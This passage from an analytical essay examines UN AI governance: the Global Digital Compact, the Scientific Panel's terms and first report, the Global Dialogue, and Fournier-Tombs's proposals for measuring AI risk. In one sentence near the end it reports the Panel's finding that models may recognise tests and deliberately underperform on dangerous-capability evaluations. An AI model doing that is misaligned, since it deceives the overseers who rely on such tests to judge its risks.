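After comparing the planned Scientific Panel with the IPCC, she made her most substantial contribution by asking all four panellists what form the panel should take and what pitfalls it should avoid. Milambo, one of the Compact's two co-facilitators, was most concerned about poor representation, including of languages that AI models handle badly. Eneström, the other, wanted the panel to be truly scientific but also linked to government decisions. Bogdan-Martin warned against a "one size fits all" design and against duplicating existing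 work. Dhar was concerned that policymakers hear about AI mainly from a few loud voices with commercial motives.

When asked what negotiation had removed from the Compact, Milambo named a public dashboard for tracking progress against the targets. Eneström did not say which measurable commitments they had given up, and neither said who had objected.

The adopted text contains some measurable promises on other subjects. Governments said they would aim for a 50% increase in the data available for monitoring the Sustainable Development Goals, and they committed to develop ways of connecting the 2.6 billion people who were still offline. The AI section has no numerical target, only a few procedural deadlines, such as the one for the Secretary-General's financing options. Governments requested an "implementation map" of what the UN and others are contributing, rather than a dashboard. Such a map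 can show who is working on AI capacity in Zambia, but not whether that capacity has increased.

### From the Compact to the resolution

Fournier-Tombs wrote in a September 2025 article for The Global Observatory that the Compact included two of the Advisory Body's final recommendations, the panel and the dialogue, and that an "arduous process" led by Costa Rica and Spain followed. She described the whole effort as a two-year endeavour that began with the creation of the Advisory Body.

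Her count of two is right for new institutions, although the Compact has traces of the other five recommendations. The Compact and the final report took shape in parallel, so governments did not choose two from a finished list of seven, as her summary suggests. The panel had an early advantage because an assessment function had been first on the members' list since the interim report.

Fournier-Tombs did not say what the governments disagreed about, but successive drafts of the resolution suggest that military AI was one of the subjects. In a UN General Assembly draft from June 2025, the preamble only described the Compact as covering the non-military domain. A second draft later that month added that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, the next draft also limited the activities of the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, and this wording remained in the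 final text. Some governments evidently wanted to be sure that the panel would not assess their weapons, a question the 2023 note had left open.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States and Paraguay must have cast their votes against the Scientific Panel in a separate decision.

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), addresses several pitfalls that the panellists had named a year earlier. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot serve. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue and can update the Assembly up to twice a year, which provides the link to policy that Eneström wanted. The resolution does less to address Dhar's concern about commercial influence. The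 Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged voluntary contributions from companies, among others, provided these are public.

Both institutions have smaller roles than the Advisory Body's members recommended. The Global Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, for up to two days, and its list of topics does not include sharing AI incidents. The Scientific Panel produces one summary report a year, with thematic briefs if it thinks them necessary, and the resolution does not mention extra reports on new risks.

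These cuts matter most for the members' plan to watch for signs that the world needs a stronger agency. They had suggested that the panel commission research on whether one is needed and that the dialogue become a place to report incidents. Under the resolution, the panel analyses existing research, and its report must be "non-prescriptive". The panel could report that AI systems were becoming harder to control, but it could not tell governments to create an agency. Governments may reconsider the terms of both bodies at the high-level review of the Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

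## What she thinks the UN can deliver

Fournier-Tombs expects the UN to produce an account of AI's risks that governments can accept despite their different interests. In her September 2025 article for The Global Observatory, she called global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI harms. She argued that the UN has long experience building such consensus, most famously through the IPCC. She did not predict that a treaty or a regulator would follow.

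The UNU-CPR podcast notes do not include her answer on what the UN can realistically do, so this section has to rely on her writing.

### Does scientific agreement have to come first?

Taken literally, her claim is too strong. Governments agreed on both UNESCO's recommendation and the Global Digital Compact before the Scientific Panel existed, and Fournier-Tombs herself helped develop the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs before the Panel had published anything. She probably means commitments that are durable and specific enough to change behaviour. That reading fits a brief she wrote with Velasco and two other colleagues in December 2025. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* warned that AI policies without a scientific foundation could be "torn down and rebuilt".

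Consensus may not be enough, even if it is necessary. The brief gives the example of an assessment of the world's agricultural knowledge and technology, which more than 400 experts carried out between 2005 and 2008. They favoured agroecology, which applies ecological principles to farming, and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions, since they considered the work rigorous. But the experts had taken a side on farm policy, which the Scientific Panel's terms of reference forbid, so a more neutral report might have been better received.

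Genetically modified crops are a clearer test of whether scientific consensus ends a public dispute. Over several decades, scientists came to agree that approved crops are no more dangerous to health than conventional ones, but the public argument continued, moving to ethics, economics and governance.

Fournier-Tombs never wrote that consensus would be enough. A year earlier, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had stated this limit more directly in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), writing that shared science had been necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation but "does not guarantee" cooperation.

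Timing is a more serious problem for her claim. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. If so, governments will have to make some commitments before scientists agree. Yearly reports, which Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors wanted in 2023, would shorten the wait but not remove it.

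### Four ways to assess risk

In the 2025 article, Fournier-Tombs cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that lists 1,600 AI risks. The Scientific Panel therefore has to choose what to measure. She wanted a way of measuring risks that the Panel could repeat every year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether AI policy was working. She described four approaches that the UN already uses for other risks.

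| Approach | Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Level | Her main precedent | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Global | IPCC | One method for everyone; a clear view of cross-border risks | Can miss local problems |
| National assessment by the UN | UN | UN | National | Famine classification | Comparison between countries; help for those with few experts | Expensive, with many national agencies to coordinate |
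| National self-reporting | Governments | Governments, then the UN | National and global | Epidemic, aviation and nuclear risk | Local knowledge; governments take responsibility | Uneven, late or incomplete reports |
| Shared data hub | UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank climate data portal | Easy access to data from many sources | Little use to countries without analysts |

Fournier-Tombs gave no cost for the data hub, so the one in the table is an inference.

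The famine precedent is hard to apply to AI because it depends on an agreed threshold for intervention. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification rates hunger on a five-level scale, and in her account, intervention can begin once a country passes level 2. AI has no such threshold, so governments would first have to agree how much harm requires a response and who would provide it. The Scientific Panel cannot decide this for them.

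Self-reporting faces a different difficulty because it works best when an international agreement requires it, and no global agreement does so for AI. Fournier-Tombs noted that under some international agreements, countries must monitor a risk, and the UN gives them a framework, collects their reports and asks for missing data. In her view, this kind of commitment on AI has to wait for scientific consensus. Until then, governments would report only if they wanted to.

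She advised the Panel to start with a global assessment if it wanted a report ready for a Global Dialogue in 2026, and to add the two kinds of national assessment over time. Countries differ in their use of AI, tolerance for risk and policies, so a global report cannot show whether a particular law protects anyone. She suggested that an outside observatory assess countries on the Panel's behalf and publish its data, which would also create a data hub. She named the OECD and UNESCO observatories as candidates. Pouget and colleagues noted that the OECD has 38 mostly wealthy members and a reputation as a club of rich nations, so UNESCO might be the easier choice politically. New AI institutes and ministries could handle the self-reporting.

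AI can harm people who have never used it, so her assumption that there is little AI risk where there is little AI adoption is doubtful. The Scientific Panel cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. These children's risk depends on what other people do with AI, possibly in another country.

### An invented example

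Suppose country A has 60 million AI users and 600 harmful incidents in a year, or 10 per million users. Country B has 2 million users and 60 incidents, or 30 per million. Together they have 660 incidents among 62 million users, a pooled rate of about 10.6 per million. This is close to A's rate because A has 97% of the users.

1. A global assessment would report about 10.6 per million. Nobody reading it would learn that users in B face three times the risk of users in A.
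2. A national assessment by the UN would find both rates, using the same definition of an incident. It would need investigators who know B's languages and online services.
3. Self-reporting would depend on B's government. If officials there detected only 20 of the 60 incidents, they would report 10 per million, the same as A. If they counted well, they might also be able to explain the problem, such as a scam on a local mobile payment service.
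4. A data hub would publish the users and incidents for each country. Anyone could then work out B's rate, but someone would have to do it, and B might have few researchers looking.

The following year, incidents fall to 540 in A and double to 120 in B. The total is still 660, so with the same number of users the pooled rate does not change, even though B's rate has risen to 60 per million. A government relying on the global figure would miss the increase in B.

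Fournier-Tombs also wanted "backward compatibility", a software term for new versions that still work with old files. Here it means that each year's results should be comparable with earlier ones. If the Panel began to count near misses as incidents, B's count might rise from 60 to 90, and its rate from 30 to 45 per million, without any extra harm. The Panel could avoid misleading readers by also publishing the count under the old definition.

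### What makes a panel credible

The December 2025 brief is more about designing scientific panels than measuring risk. Its first author, Lucia Velasco, headed AI policy at the UN office that runs the secretariat for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so the brief is partly an insider's account.

Velasco and colleagues thought panels are more credible when they assess evidence and leave regulation to others. Their model was the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which dates from 1955. It evaluates the effects of radiation but sets no standards, and regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings. This is a helpful precedent for Fournier-Tombs's position because it shows how a panel can matter if a body that has power relies on its work. The radiation committee also has steady funding from the UN's regular budget, while the Scientific Panel depends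 on existing resources and voluntary contributions.

The four authors approved of making the Scientific Panel independent of governments. They accepted that line-by-line approval gives the IPCC political support from 195 governments, but it also slows the work and lets governments soften the summaries. They wanted the panel to include social scientists and to use companies' knowledge without creating conflicts of interest, but they did not explain how to persuade companies to share it. Pouget and colleagues were more concrete, suggesting that trusted intermediaries collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it to scientists.

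### One report or two

Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single organisation could produce a report that was fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. In August 2024, a month before governments adopted the Compact, they proposed two:

- The UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years. Governments would help to write it, as they do at the IPCC, so that they would be more likely to accept the findings.
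- A separate body would publish a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Independent scientists would control the text, and the host might be the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might give less attention to the risks of advanced AI and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They conceded, however, that a UN-led scientific report was probably the best option if there could be only one. Governments then created roughly the kind of process they had warned against, a UN panel of independent experts that reports every year on almost every civilian use of AI.

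In practice, the UN's Scientific Panel and a yearly report on advanced AI are separate efforts, and the report has continued outside the UN. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that the two efforts share experts. They had also warned the UN not to rely on the outside report as its only source on advanced AI, since some governments might then feel excluded. Their proposal also included a slow report that governments would help to write, but this part has not been carried out.

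The UN's choice made a quick report possible. The Scientific Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its report four months later, far faster than the IPCC does. But agreement among the panel's 40 experts does not mean that governments agree, and Fournier-Tombs's argument depends on both. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council's article and had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thought scientific panels lose authority unless they balance credibility with political legitimacy.

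### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel began as Fournier-Tombs had predicted. It published a global assessment in time for the Global Dialogue, with findings arranged by subject rather than by country. The report represents a "broad consensus", although no member had to endorse every point. The Panel includes two American and two Chinese scientists, who put their names to the report even though the United States had voted against the Panel.

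The members agreed on many points, some of them alarming. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. On other questions, they agreed mainly that the evidence is inadequate. They could not say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, or how much more likely it makes biological attacks by private groups.

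Some of the results support her case for national data. The Panel cited an American study that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The two studies are not directly comparable, but a single global figure for AI's effect on jobs would be misleading.

She had also asked whether AI regulations work. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company codes to binding laws, but found little evidence of their real-world effects. It plans a separate brief on the subject.

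Comparing results from year to year will be harder than she suggested. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Scores on a harder replacement would not be comparable. The Panel also reported that models may recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. Counts of actual harm would be more consistent from year to year. The OECD and MIT already keep incident databases, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents.

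The Panel came close to giving advice in places. It called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for regular talks between governments, AI developers and scientists, and wrote that the Secretary-General's proposed global fund "may help". These statements are mild, but a government that already distrusts the UN could read them as the UN making a case for itself.

The Panel's first report is preliminary, and a fuller one is planned for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The fuller report would be the first to show whether the Panel repeats any of its measurements.

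### The first Global Dialogue

Governments had the report for only five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, most UN members took part, which none of the smaller AI forums can match.

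The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement between governments. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these included the views that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist. Few governments would dispute either point. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identified child protection as another recurring theme. It also found that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

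Governments' statements differ on human rights, for example. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of these statements found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The statements from Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. These omissions do not necessarily mean opposition, and Japan's suggests that this is not simply a split between rich and poor countries. Still, the difference is probably about priorities, so better evidence on AI's risks would not necessarily resolve it.

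It is too early to tell whether the Panel's work will change any government's position. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a fairer test, because its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. In November 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* encouraged the co-chairs to use the Panel's findings as a "scientific compass" when planning the Dialogue.

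### "Mostly powerless"

In the same month as Fournier-Tombs's article, the London think tank Chatham House published a gloomier assessment, *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), which called the new arrangements a "symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless" in practice. It said the UN was short of money and the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology companies. It also cited worsening rivalry between the United States and China, and the inability of either the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue to enforce anything.

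Fournier-Tombs's and Chatham House's verdicts are compatible, because she hoped for shared knowledge rather than enforcement. Chatham House also thought the UN could help set the agenda and encourage new norms, which can be influential without being binding. They differ in emphasis, with Fournier-Tombs presenting the Panel as the foundation for later commitments and Chatham House seeing little reason to expect powerful states to build on it.

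Events so far fit Chatham House's account slightly better. It had asked whether the new bodies could raise the alarm about an AI catastrophe and then broker the cooperation needed to prevent one. The Scientific Panel has raised some alarm, warning that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, which could have catastrophic results. There is little sign of the new bodies brokering cooperation. A post on EJIL: Talk! found that governments' statements offered very little on where countries might deal with threats to peace and security from AI development.

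They thought countries were most likely to make real commitments on widening access to AI and building the skills to govern it. Poorer countries want this help, it fits the UN's existing development work, and no powerful state would have to give up control of its own AI industry. The national assessments that Fournier-Tombs recommended would also be useful here, since anyone running a fund or training programme needs to know which countries lack computing power or trained staff, and whether the help is working.
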